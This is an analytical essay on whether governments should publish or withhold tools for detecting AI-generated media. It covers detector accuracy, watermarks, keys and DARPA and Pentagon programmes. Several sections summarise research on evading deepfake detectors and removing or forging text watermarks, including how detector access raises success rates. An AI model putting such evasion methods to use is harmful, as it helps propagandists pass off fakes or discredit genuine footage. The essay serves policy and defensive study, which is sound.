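# Should Governments Keep Synthetic Content Detection Capabilities Secret or Public?

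## What exactly could a government keep secret or make public?

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. People use it for propaganda, fraud and sexual abuse, so governments want to be able to recognise it. They can build or buy detection tools, look for weaknesses in the hidden marks that AI companies put into their systems' output, and obtain the secret keys needed to read those marks. Governments can choose how much to reveal about each of these. An opponent who understands a detector can try to evade it, but if only one agency can see the detector, it protects few people and everyone else has to trust the agency's claims about what is synthetic.

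In the last days of the 2024 US presidential campaign, a video appeared to show people from Haiti voting illegally in several Georgia counties. Georgia's Secretary of State refuted it. On 1 November, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued a joint statement with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The statement attributed the video to Russian influence actors, citing "information available to the IC" (the intelligence community) and earlier Russian activity (ODNI, 2024). The agencies did not explain their method, and they called the video "manufactured" without specifying whether AI was used. A week earlier, ODNI (2024) had used almost the same wording about a video of someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania.

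The agencies published their verdict but kept the basis for it secret. They could instead have stayed silent and left the rebuttal to state officials. They could also have explained how they reached the verdict or, if they had relied on a forensic tool, released it so that newsrooms could check the next video themselves.

Official silence can also do harm. On 20 October 2026 a likely AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. That count may be inflated, since Meduza's *deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Russian bots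 inflate views on similar clips. Almost twenty-four hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, which Brandt thinks is especially likely when there is no authoritative rebuttal. CISA did not respond to the Associated Press, whose report ran as MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), and an academic, Hany Farid of Dartmouth College, gave the public verdict instead. Congress did receive a classified assessment of foreign influence efforts, which two Democratic lawmakers then described to reporters, according to Matishak's *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (2026). Their accounts don't establish whether any agency had examined the Talarico video, so the government may not have had a verdict to withhold.

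### How anyone can tell that content is synthetic

A forensic detector works from the content alone. Its makers either train a model to tell genuine examples from synthetic ones or write a test for statistical patterns common in AI output. They need no help from the provider (the company or group that offers the generating system), which matters to a government whose opponent will not cooperate. They do need training examples that resemble the content the detector will be used on. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes a contest that Facebook ran with $1 million in prizes. One leading entry correctly classified about 83% of Facebook's own test videos but only about 57% of videos from real users. The best entry on the users' videos classified about 65% correctly, while random guessing would get 50%.

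Those results date from 2020, and both generators and detectors have changed much since. The difficulty remains, because the traces depend on the generator and generators keep improving. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), notes that researchers have measured the error rates of such detectors only on limited datasets, and that no theory guarantees how often a detector will wrongly flag genuine material. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier for AI-written text because it was too inaccurate.

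A watermark is a hidden signal that the provider's system puts into content while generating it. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) compares the statistical kind to loaded dice. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the provider can tilt the choice towards a favoured set of words, which a secret key and the preceding words determine afresh at each step. If the favoured set always contains half the vocabulary, ordinary text of 200 words will contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is nearly six standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. The tester can therefore calculate the risk of a false alarm without training examples.

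The method also requires that the provider has embedded a watermark, that the tester has the key, and that the content allows some variation in what the model generates. Srinivasan observes that a children's story allows plenty of variation, computer code less, and a recitation of the Declaration of Independence none. A provider that releases its model for anyone to download also loses control over what users generate with it.

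A tester needs the verification key, which in most deployed schemes is the same secret that embeds the mark. In the dice example, someone who knows which words count can remove the mark by avoiding them, or forge it by deliberately using them in a text the provider's system never produced. Cryptographers have designed schemes that publish or split the key to prevent both attacks.

Signed metadata is a record of origin that software attaches to a file and signs cryptographically, as in the standard from C2PA, a coalition that grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others. Checking the signature requires no secret information, so a government has little to hide. The method works only if software signs the file when it is created and platforms keep the record. Anyone can remove the record, and a file without one may be synthetic or genuine.

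Fact-checkers already combine these methods. In November 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) reported running a viral image through three online forensic detectors and a check for SynthID, a watermark that Google developed. All four pointed to AI, but only the watermark check identified a source, with the result "made or edited with OpenAI". A month earlier, OpenAI's Verify tool had found a SynthID mark in a video of a policeman freeing a bear cub, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026).

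### Detectors, watermark attacks and keys

Debates about "detection capabilities" tend to run together three things that a government would hold in quite different ways.

If a government's own forensic detector becomes public, opponents learn how to evade it, and everyone else can use it.

A method of removing, forging or reading someone else's watermark exploits a weakness in a company's product. The company can repair the weakness only if somebody reports it, and publishing the method before the repair lets anyone use it. A repair also comes too late for content already in circulation. An intelligence service might prefer to keep the method secret so that it can read marks a foreign provider has not explained, or remove marks from its own material.

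A government that holds a provider's verification key can check content for the provider's mark without asking the provider. This doesn't depend on a weakness in the system, since the provider chose the key and knows it. If the same key is also used to create the mark, the government can forge it too. If the key leaks, the provider can mark new content with a different one, but older content keeps the old mark, and nobody can then be sure whether that mark is authentic.

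Srinivasan thought evasion was the more typical attack and called the future importance of forgery speculative. But governments have more reason than most to worry about forgery, since a forged watermark on genuine footage of a crime or a battlefield would help the people incriminated by the footage claim it was AI-generated.

For each capability, a government can disclose some elements and withhold others:

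| Element | Forensic detector | Method against a watermark | Verification key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | That the agency can screen, say, cloned voices | That a named watermark has a weakness | That the agency holds a provider's key |
| Method | The design and the traces it relies on | The steps of the attack | The watermarking algorithm, without the key |
| Training data | The genuine and synthetic examples behind it | Any marked samples used to develop the attack | Usually none |
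| Weights or key | The trained model itself | Working attack code | The key itself |
| Error rates | Misses and false alarms, overall or by generator | How often it succeeds, and the damage to quality | How often unmarked content matches by chance |
| Query access | A service that returns verdicts | A service that reads marks | A service that checks marks and keeps the key on its server |
| Individual verdicts | "This video is synthetic" | "Someone forged this mark" | "This file carries the provider's mark" |

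An overall error rate is fairly safe to publish, because an opponent learns only roughly how often to expect success. Error rates for each generator are riskier, because they show a propagandist which generator is most likely to evade detection. Publishing training data carries a similar risk. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) warn in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* that an adversary who obtains the training data can look for blind spots, the kinds of manipulation missing from the examples.

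### What an error rate means in use

The false positive rate is the share of genuine content that a detector wrongly flags as synthetic. People easily mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong, which can be very different.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 items are synthetic, it would correctly flag 950 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine items. Under 9% of its 10,940 flags would be correct.

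Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would cut the same detector's false alarms to 999, and just under half of its flags would be right. But 0.1% is about the lowest error rate Zhao and colleagues found in published tests of forensic detectors. Srinivasan judged even 1% too high for many practical uses, such as spam filtering and education.

The share of synthetic items among those checked matters as much as the detector. If an analyst examines only clips that already look suspicious, and half of them are synthetic, the original detector with its 1% rate is right in about 99% of its flags. A tool that works well on one disputed video can therefore work badly as a filter for a whole platform. Leibowicz and colleagues, writing when genuine videos outnumbered synthetic ones by millions to one, concluded that a flag from platform-wide screening was very unlikely to be correct. Synthetic video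 is far more common now, so such a flag is more likely to be correct, though how much more depends on the platform. A government that releases a detector for general use therefore has to explain which of these situations its error figures describe.

### The exposure ladder

Leibowicz and colleagues use the term "detection dilemma" for the central difficulty, which is that wider access to a detector makes it easier to evade. With ten specialists from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work, they set out five levels of detector exposure, or how much of a detector outsiders can see.

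Private use is the most closed option. One organisation, or a closed coalition, runs the detector, and outsiders may not even know it exists, so an opponent has nothing to test against. But secrecy does not improve a poor detector, which will still miss kinds of synthetic content it was not trained on.

Under controlled access, the owner keeps the detector on its own server and lets vetted users submit files. Leibowicz and colleagues explore the levels of access through fictional characters, including Nancy, who runs technology for a state's covert propaganda. She steals a reporter's password and uses it to test her next fake, but the company hosting the detector notices the jump in traffic and locks the account. Stray and colleagues describe a narrower arrangement, in which a newsroom without an account forwards a single suspicious file to an allied group that has one. An agency could check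 files this way without giving outsiders direct access to the detector.

A government could publish an untrained model, which is the detector's full design without its weights, the numerical settings a model acquires in training. Nancy's staff could use it to train their own copy, but a teenager with a phone app could not. The copy would not match the original exactly, so the original might still catch a fake that beats the copy, but Nancy's chances of evading detection would be much better.

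Open queries give anyone black-box access, meaning they can submit content and see the verdict. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that an attacker can beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by trying, on average, 1,000 slightly altered versions of the same fake. This assumes that each version has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of evading detection. Versions of one clip are not independent, and a clever attacker learns from each verdict, so the figure is only illustrative. Later experiments measured how much access helps attackers.

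The most open option is for the developer to publish the trained model. This gives outsiders white-box access, meaning they can see the detector's inner workings. An attacker can then run the detector on their own computer and train a generator against it until the generator's output no longer contains the traces it detects. If one capable person does this and shares the code, people who lack the skill to do it themselves can use it too.

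The ladder works well for forensic detectors but poorly for watermark keys. A provider can publish its full watermarking algorithm and lose fairly little as long as the key stays secret, because someone who rebuilds the algorithm with a different key still cannot read the provider's marks. An opponent who rebuilds a published forensic detector gets much closer to the original.

Verdicts reveal information about a detector at every level of disclosure except the most private. Leibowicz and colleagues rank immediate removal or labelling by a platform as the strongest signal to an adversary, since it shows at once which content the detector catches. A government's public statement about a particular video ranks just below, and aggregate statistics give no signal. Naming the tool or the trace behind a verdict gives the adversary more information, but they add that leaving out the explanation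 may make people less willing to believe the verdict. The agencies behind the Georgia statement left out the explanation and accepted the risk of being disbelieved.

### Why keep quiet, and why publish

The case for secrecy is that opponents can learn from each use of a detector, and a good detector is expensive to replace. Fraud investigators have long relied on their methods staying obscure for a while for this reason. A watermark weakness that becomes public before the provider has repaired it helps forgers, and a leaked key may do more harm.

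On the other side, journalists, courts and human rights groups need detectors but, as Stray and colleagues point out, are less likely than large companies to have effective ones, especially in poorer countries. Researchers need to examine a tool to find its faults. People whose genuine videos an agency labels fake have little basis for a challenge if the agency will not disclose even an error rate. A quick public finding can also reach people while a false claim is still spreading.

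The value of secrecy depends on the opponent. Leibowicz and colleagues concede that withholding detectors might not stop adversaries with intelligence services, who can steal or recreate a model. It would mostly stop amateurs from picking up ready-made evasion tools. Secrecy is therefore least useful to a government that mainly fears a foreign intelligence service. Such a government could do better by hiding the detector's existence, but then it could not cite the detector publicly when a fake video appeared.

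## How much easier does access to a detector make evasion?

With a copy of a forensic detector, an attacker can get nearly any fake past it. Without a copy, the attacker does much worse, though sometimes well enough to worry an agency that relies on secrecy. By contrast, attackers can often remove a watermark from text without seeing the detector, but forging one usually takes detailed access.

### Forensic detectors under attack

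Most forensic detectors are neural networks that pass an image through a long series of calculations to produce a score for how likely it is to be fake. Anyone who has the network's weights can work backwards through the calculations to find out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would lower the score. Each change is too small to see, but an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels and the effects add up. Developers use much the same calculation to train the network, so the software for it is free and familiar.

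In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Carlini and Farid attacked a leading detector that had an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With full access to the detector, they cut its AUC to 0.0005, so it rated nearly every fake as more genuine than nearly every real image. With no access, they still cut it to 0.22.

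A team at the University of California, San Diego, then tested attacks on video detectors. According to UC San Diego's *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*, attackers with full access succeeded more than 99% of the time on uncompressed video and 85% of the time on compressed video. Attackers who could only submit frames and see the detector's estimated probabilities succeeded 86% of the time on uncompressed video and 78% on compressed video. Probabilities reveal much more than a bare verdict, so these last two figures overstate what black-box access gives an attacker who sees only the verdict. The team declined to release its code because it feared hostile parties would use it.

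In a longer paper, *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) conceded that an operator could easily block both kinds of attack by keeping the model private and limiting queries. They were more worried about transfer, in which a fake prepared against a detector the attacker has also beats one the attacker doesn't have. The researchers achieved this against several detectors. They also found that a single pattern of changes could work across many videos, so a skilled attacker could pass it on to people with no skill.

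How much a government gains by keeping its detector private depends a lot on how well attacks built on other detectors transfer to it, and the evidence is mixed. In *RAID* (2025), a test of seven detectors of AI-generated images, every attack built on a single detector succeeded at most 7.5% of the time against at least one of the other six. An attacker who relies on a single stand-in for the private detector may well fail.

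Mamede, Neto and Sequeira ran a much larger test in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026). They trained 60 detectors of fake face images, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. They then altered 2,000 manipulated images to try to fool each detector in turn, using two standard attack methods and changing no pixel by more than about 3% of its range. For each detector, they counted only the images it had caught before the attack.

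| What the attacker has | Share of previously caught fakes that pass |
|---|---|
| The target detector itself | 99.8% or 99.96%, depending on the attack method |
| All 59 other detectors, and a way to learn which altered version passes | 96.4% |
| Only detectors with a different design and without the target's full set of training fakes, and a way to learn which altered version passes | 64.5% |
| One other detector, averaged over all of them | 7.2% or 19.5%, depending on the attack method |

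Secrecy protected well against the attacker in the bottom row. The 64.5% is harder to interpret because it counts an image as a success if any of its altered versions evades detection. The test left 60 to 80 versions of each image, and a real attacker would have to submit them to find out which one worked. The figure is therefore the upper limit for that pool of stand-ins, and an attacker who gets no feedback will do much worse. Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding a model and its data is not enough against an attacker who can probe the model.

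The study also measured which similarities between the stand-in and the target detector help an attack succeed. Developers usually start from a network already trained on a general image collection or on face recognition and teach it to spot fakes, rather than training a detector from nothing. When the stand-in and the target shared that kind of pretraining, the attack success rate rose by 9 percentage points under one attack method and 21 under the other. Sharing the exact network design added 22 and 13 points, and sharing the fakes used for training added 3 and 19. An agency that mentions which public model it built on, even in passing, therefore gives attackers useful help.

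These detectors were easy targets in some respects, with an average AUC of only 0.75 on a mixture of fakes and no special defences. The usual defence is to include attacked images in the training data. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tried this on five detectors and, according to Mamede and colleagues, found its benefits less reliable when the attacker had worked from a different dataset.

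### Does a 99.9% accurate detector fall after 1,000 tries?

The estimate of 1,000 tries from Leibowicz and colleagues assumes that each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If so, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts.

However, a detector's accuracy across many different fakes can't be used to predict how often slight variations of one fake will evade it. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of fakes. It misses one clip in a thousand because that clip comes from a generator it wasn't trained on, and catches the other 999 because of a trace that runs through every frame. An attacker who starts with one of the 999 and adds a little random noise each time could submit it for years without evading the detector.

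An attacker who chooses changes deliberately instead of at random can need far fewer than 1,000 attempts. In the test by Mamede and colleagues, the 60 to 80 versions were enough to get up to 64.5% of images past the detectors, even though the attacker had no closely matching detector to practise on. Those detectors were much less accurate than 99.9%, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 1,000 is the wrong number to plan around. The real number could be dozens or effectively infinite.

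The operator can also partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a system that compares each new submission with earlier ones to find the runs of near-copies that an attack produces. In tests on two standard collections of everyday images, it recognised attacks after an average of about 20 submissions for one collection and 45 for the other. Nobody has shown that these numbers hold for deepfake detectors, and an attacker can spread submissions over many accounts. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that an adversary can hide among ordinary users on a large platform. An agency that serves a few hundred vetted newsrooms has far fewer users to check.

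Serrano, Umlil and Thomas go further and argue that attacks needing full access to the model or very many queries are mostly unrealistic, since operators of deployed detectors seldom allow either. This fairly describes a well-run private service, but not a detector whose weights a government has posted online or a free public checker that gives anyone a percentage score.

### Failures that need no attacker

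Secrecy protects only the accuracy a detector already has, which is often poor in use. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine published detectors on five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They used 271 real clips and 2,420 synthetic ones that they made with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 on these clips, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier collection of face swaps and talking faces.

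The detector that had previously scored highest, at 0.94, fell to 0.50. On clips from the commercial generators alone it scored 0.35, so it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real footage. People watching without sound also struggled, recognising 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The test therefore shows how far a detector can fall behind when nobody retrains it, and a detector trained on recent generators might do much better. Results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated on social media during 2024, give some support for this. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detection system, open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on these fakes, which left them close to guessing,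 and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. But the open-source detectors improved significantly once researchers retrained them on a representative sample of such fakes, according to anlen and Wojciak in *TRIED*, a study from the human rights organisation WITNESS.

Other drops in accuracy are milder. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) cites a detector that scored about 99% on two controlled collections but 80% to 81% on WildDeepfake, whose fakes come from the internet. A government should expect some drop of this kind from its detector's laboratory score, even when the fakes are not especially new.

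Commercial detectors tend to do better than open-source ones. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 tools on the same 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial services had the best typical scores, general-purpose AI models came next, and most of the open-source detectors trailed. Nobody was attacking the tools in this test, so the commercial advantage probably comes from better or newer training data rather than from secrecy. The test included only 21 genuine images, so a single false alarm moves a tool's false positive rate by nearly five percentage points. The other 79 images were fake, so a tool that calls everything fake would get 79% accuracy, which is a good reason to distrust any agency or vendor that publishes accuracy alone.

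Anlen and Wojciak collected cases from a rapid response group that WITNESS runs for fact-checkers and journalists. Detection tools failed on a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine because the picture quality was poor. Loud music hid the relevant traces in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia. Detectors could not determine whether a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan was authentic, because radio speech has different frequencies from the speech they were trained on. In another Sudanese case, the tool could not process the local language. Heavy compression and darker skin tones, which many training datasets underrepresent, caused problems with a video of a Ghanaian politician.

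In most of these failures the detector gave no answer, but in some it gave a wrong one. Online detectors labelled a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, as fake. None of these failures required anyone to know anything about the detectors, because messaging apps compress files, people record in noisy rooms, and most of the world's languages barely appear in the training data.

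At the success rates that Mamede and colleagues measured, a detector that catches 90 of every 100 fakes would still catch roughly 72 to 84 if it stayed secret and the attacker worked from one stand-in detector. If its weights leaked, it would catch almost none. If the detector went two years without retraining and caught only 50 fakes before any evasion, secrecy would preserve 40 to 46 of those catches. But if it also flagged half of all genuine clips, it would be doing no better than chance, and those catches would be worthless. An agency therefore gains little by keeping a detector secret unless it also keeps it up to date.

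### What access adds for watermarks

Text watermarks allow a cleaner measurement, because the tester knows exactly how often unmarked text will set off the detector. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander et al., 2026) reports the first systematic comparison of attacks at each level of access. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which has developed its own watermark.

The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answer 1,000 questions in about 360 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). They watermarked the answers with Gumbel-max, which uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to assign a random-looking number to every candidate for the next token, then favours candidates with high numbers. Averaged over all possible keys, each candidate comes up as often as it would without the watermark. The detector recalculates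 the numbers and checks whether the chosen tokens scored higher than expected by chance. In the two-key version, the generator picks one of two keys at random for each token. The researchers set the false positive rate at 0.1%.

For removal, the attacker tried to alter the marked answers so that they would get past the detector. For forgery, the attacker tried to alter 1,000 answers written by people so that the detector would flag them. The table gives the success rates when the attacker has no access to a detector, when the detector returns only yes or no, and when it reveals the score of every token.

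| Attack on the two-key watermark | No detector | Yes/no verdict | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

Rephrasing evades detection so often without access to the detector that access can't add much. The attacker simply asked a smaller model than the one that wrote the answers to reword them. A yes/no verdict from the detector helps a little because the attacker can stop at the first rewording that passes, and so change the text slightly less.

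The second row is the exception. Someone who needs to keep the wording almost intact, as in a fabricated official letter, fails without the detector but almost always succeeds with access to its full scores. So the common claim that removal doesn't need the detector holds when a rewrite is acceptable, which is probably the case for most spam and most student essays.

Forgery depends heavily on access to the detector. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about one in a thousand unmarked texts is classified as marked by chance, so a rewrite that ignores the key tends to make a marked text look unmarked. A forger needs the reverse, a text that matches a key they have never seen, and random edits almost never produce one. Repeated "no" verdicts don't help because they don't indicate which edits brought the text closer to a match, whereas a score for each token does.

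An attacker who edits blindly also gets much less from each try than the 1,000-try estimate assumes. In the yes/no results, the forger in the bottom row submitted the text after every edit, or roughly 20 times for an answer of average length. If each submission had carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, about 2% of the forgeries would have succeeded, but the measured rate was 0.1%. The rate was lower because successive versions of a text differ by a single word, so their scores hardly differ.

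Milis and colleagues also considered a detector that returns a single overall number for the text, such as the probability that an unmarked text would score as high. They found that it reveals nearly as much as full scores, because the attacker can see how the number changes after each edit. A public checker is therefore safer if it returns only a verdict, without even a percentage.

Results vary a good deal between watermarks. The same team also tested a kind that favours a secret set of words. When the detector gave full scores, forgery by rephrasing succeeded 79% of the time against the one-key version of this watermark, while forgery by word edits succeeded less than 2% of the time. A government has to test a particular detector to know what it would risk by exposing it.

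Keeping the detector private doesn't rule out forgery either. An attacker can change a few words in a watermarked text, for instance by inserting somebody's name into a defamatory sentence, and the watermark will usually survive. Researchers have also reconstructed watermarks from large collections of marked output. When Milis and colleagues tried this, they could forge most texts if the scheme looked back over two tokens, but at most 3% if it looked back over three. They propose a design with one public key and one private key, so that users can check texts while the provider can still spot forgeries.

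### Can any watermark withstand removal?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark for generative AI can exist, so the high removal rates are not specific to one scheme. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the content's quality. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or light editing.

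They assume that the attacker, given a prompt and two responses, can tell whether one is worse. They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, repeated often enough, can turn any good response into practically any other.

In the proof, the attacker then changes the marked response a little, keeps the change if the quality holds up, and repeats this. After enough steps, the result is close to a random pick from all the good responses. Any usable detector must have a low false positive rate, so nearly all good responses are unmarked, and the result will almost certainly be unmarked too. The argument doesn't depend on the key, so hiding it doesn't help. The attacker also doesn't need a model as capable as the one that produced the content.

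The researchers tried this on three text watermarks. The average signals fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the conventional threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts. The researchers also removed watermarks from two image systems.

The conclusion is open to several objections. The theorem guarantees a response of equal quality, but that response may not have the same meaning. This is enough for a student who wants any good essay on the topic. A propagandist who needs to keep a particular accusation must count it as part of the quality, which narrows the range of usable texts. The second assumption may also fail for some material. The experiments covered text and still images, and it is less clear that a series of small changes can produce as wide a range of good video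 or speech. Finally, the theorem shows that an efficient attack exists, but not that ordinary people will bother to use one.

Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks remain useful for tracing an unaltered image or for making mass-produced misinformation more expensive. Two years earlier, Leibowicz and colleagues had similarly concluded that marks added by default in consumer apps would catch teenagers, and partisans who share whatever they find, but would not stop a state.

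Later work has mostly made removal look easier. Milis and colleagues cite 2025 research by Diaa and others, who trained models to reword marked text. Those models evaded every watermark in the test, including ones they had not been trained against, with negligible loss of quality and without querying a detector. The 82% in the table came from simple rephrasing, so it is a low estimate of what a determined attacker can do without access to a detector. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and AI models in late 2026 are far better judges of quality than those of 2023.

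If this is right, a government gains little protection against watermark removal by keeping its detector secret. The better reason for secrecy is to prevent forgery, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The dispute over obscurity

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. The modern version of his principle is that only the key should need to be secret. An army can change a key much faster than it can replace a machine issued to every regiment, and the enemy will eventually get hold of one of those machines. Security specialists often shorten this to a rule against "security through obscurity."

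The principle fits watermarks well, at least against forgery, because a watermark has a key to hide, but a forensic detector has no key. Its weights are a poor substitute because an attacker can train a similar detector and practise on that, whereas knowing one person's cipher key doesn't help anybody guess another's. Replacing the weights also means retraining the network, and if the developers start from the same public model and the same fakes, the new weights will share many of the old weaknesses.

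Defenders of obscurity reply that plenty of useful defences have no key. Fraud and spam teams rely on rules that work until the other side learns them, and then write new ones. Leibowicz and colleagues criticise researchers who, on principle, publish ways to beat detectors, and say that they ignore this history. In deepfake detection, researchers once noticed that people in fake videos didn't blink properly and built a detector around it. As Hussain and colleagues explain, developers of fakes could get round it by including pictures of closed eyes in the training material, so it was useful only until they thought about blinking.

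A detector that a committed opponent will eventually beat can still be worth having, because it makes convincing fakes slower and harder to produce. Researchers quoted in VentureBeat's *researchers fool deepfake detectors into classifying fake images as real* made this point, but also warned that a fake becomes more credible once it has passed a forensic classifier. This is a serious risk for a government, since an official tool that wrongly labels a fake as genuine could help a propagandist more than having no official tool would.

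One argument against secrecy is that outsiders can test published detectors. Because developers had published nine detectors, Shykula and colleagues could show that the detectors had fallen behind. If an agency's private detector had fallen just as far behind, neither the public nor perhaps the agency would know. Deshmukh and colleagues complain that outsiders rarely verify the accuracy figures that commercial vendors advertise. Open competitions also draw in people an agency would never hire. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a contest with 511 registered participants, in which 20 teams produced valid detectors. The images came from 42 generators, and many were cropped, blurred or compressed.

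Secret detectors can also leak. Leibowicz and colleagues note that a developer that shares a trained model cannot know whether the recipient has been compromised. Even without a leak, an opponent can build a close enough imitation of the detector, just as someone else may rediscover a software flaw that a government is keeping secret. An agency that assumes its detector is still secret will then keep trusting results that its opponent has learned to manipulate.

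As a compromise, Anlen and Wojciak suggest that developers should explain what a detector is for, what kinds of media it was trained on and where it fails, but keep secret the source code and the specific traces it relies on. They warn governments that rules demanding very detailed disclosure could weaken the tools. This seems sensible, but the results on transfer complicate it. One of the more useful things an attacker can learn is which public model a detector is built on, even though that sounds like general background.

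The same results complicate the idea of keeping a detector secret for a time and then publishing it. Even if an old detector no longer catches much, publishing it can help people evade its replacement. If the agency built both from the same starting model and much of the same data, the old one is an excellent stand-in for the new one when practising evasion. Temporary secrecy works for fraud teams when they can write a new rule that has little to do with the last. An agency that wants to follow their example has to make its detectors different enough that publishing one doesn't help people evade the next.

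## What detection capabilities do governments have, and what have they published?

The US military has published some ageing detectors while passing related technology to agencies that may still depend on it. Publishing a detector carries this risk when its successor shares its origins. Governments are fairly open about the detection research they fund, but they disclose less about the tools their agencies use and very little about those tools' error rates.

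### What the Pentagon's research agency built and released

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started its Media Forensics programme, MediFor, in 2016. DARPA's *Media Forensics* says the programme was meant to produce a single platform that would detect manipulations in an image or video, show how they were made and assess whether the image or video could be trusted overall. The funded teams wrote many tests that each gave a file an integrity score, and then an algorithm that combined the scores into one. DARPA's Matt Turek explained in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* that an analyst with many files to review could start with those that scored lowest.

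Turek also described software that models how a prominent person, such as the President, moves their head and face, and compares a suspect video with the model. This approach needs a lot of genuine footage of the person, which limits it to public figures. But it doesn't depend on recognising a particular generator, so it should lose accuracy more slowly than most forensic detectors as new generators appear.

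A second programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024. Its researchers also worked on attribution (who made a fake) and whether the maker meant harm. In March 2024, DARPA opened a catalogue of SemaFor tools to researchers and companies and announced AI FORCE, a public contest to detect AI-generated images (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) added that the agency was moving SemaFor technology "to the U.S. government" and helping industry to sell it. DARPA did not name the agencies receiving the technology. It chose the company Aptima for the commercial work, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

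DARPA's public *About Analytic Catalog*, dated 19 March 2024, has 17 entries. One tool uses image compression to guess which of 30 news sites published an article. Another looks for the distortions that appear when software warps a synthetic face to fit a real head. One text detector covers seven generators, the newest of which is GPT-3.5. An image detector's training data came from generators that predate diffusion models, which later became the dominant method of image generation. For four of the speech detectors, the catalogue has only a note that code will appear soon. Two entries don't detect synthetic content. One measures political bias in language models, and the other helps a model judge misinformation.

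The catalogue contains almost nothing on accuracy, except for J-Guard, a detector of AI-written news. Its performance reportedly drops by "as little as" 7% on average under attack, so 7% is a best case.

Relying on these tools against the generators of late 2026 would be unwise. They could help an opponent only if an agency's current detector was developed from them, and DARPA's announcements don't make clear whether any was.

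### Buying a detector

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, wanted to quickly adopt ready-made tools for detecting and attributing fakes, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DIU is looking to speedily buy deepfake detection technology* (2024). In December 2024, DIU announced a two-year, $2.4 million contract with the AI company Hive, according to Perez's *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech*, although Perez confuses the company with a British smart-home brand of the same name. Hive said in a release that the contract would support the intelligence community with models for video, images and audio that run offline on the customer's premises.

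Because the detector runs offline, outsiders cannot send it test files, and Hive need not see what the analysts are checking. But Hive also sells AI services to businesses, and if those customers use much the same models as the Pentagon, an opponent could buy access through a front company and practise evading detection. DIU and Hive did not state in their announcements how far the Pentagon's version differs from the commercial one.

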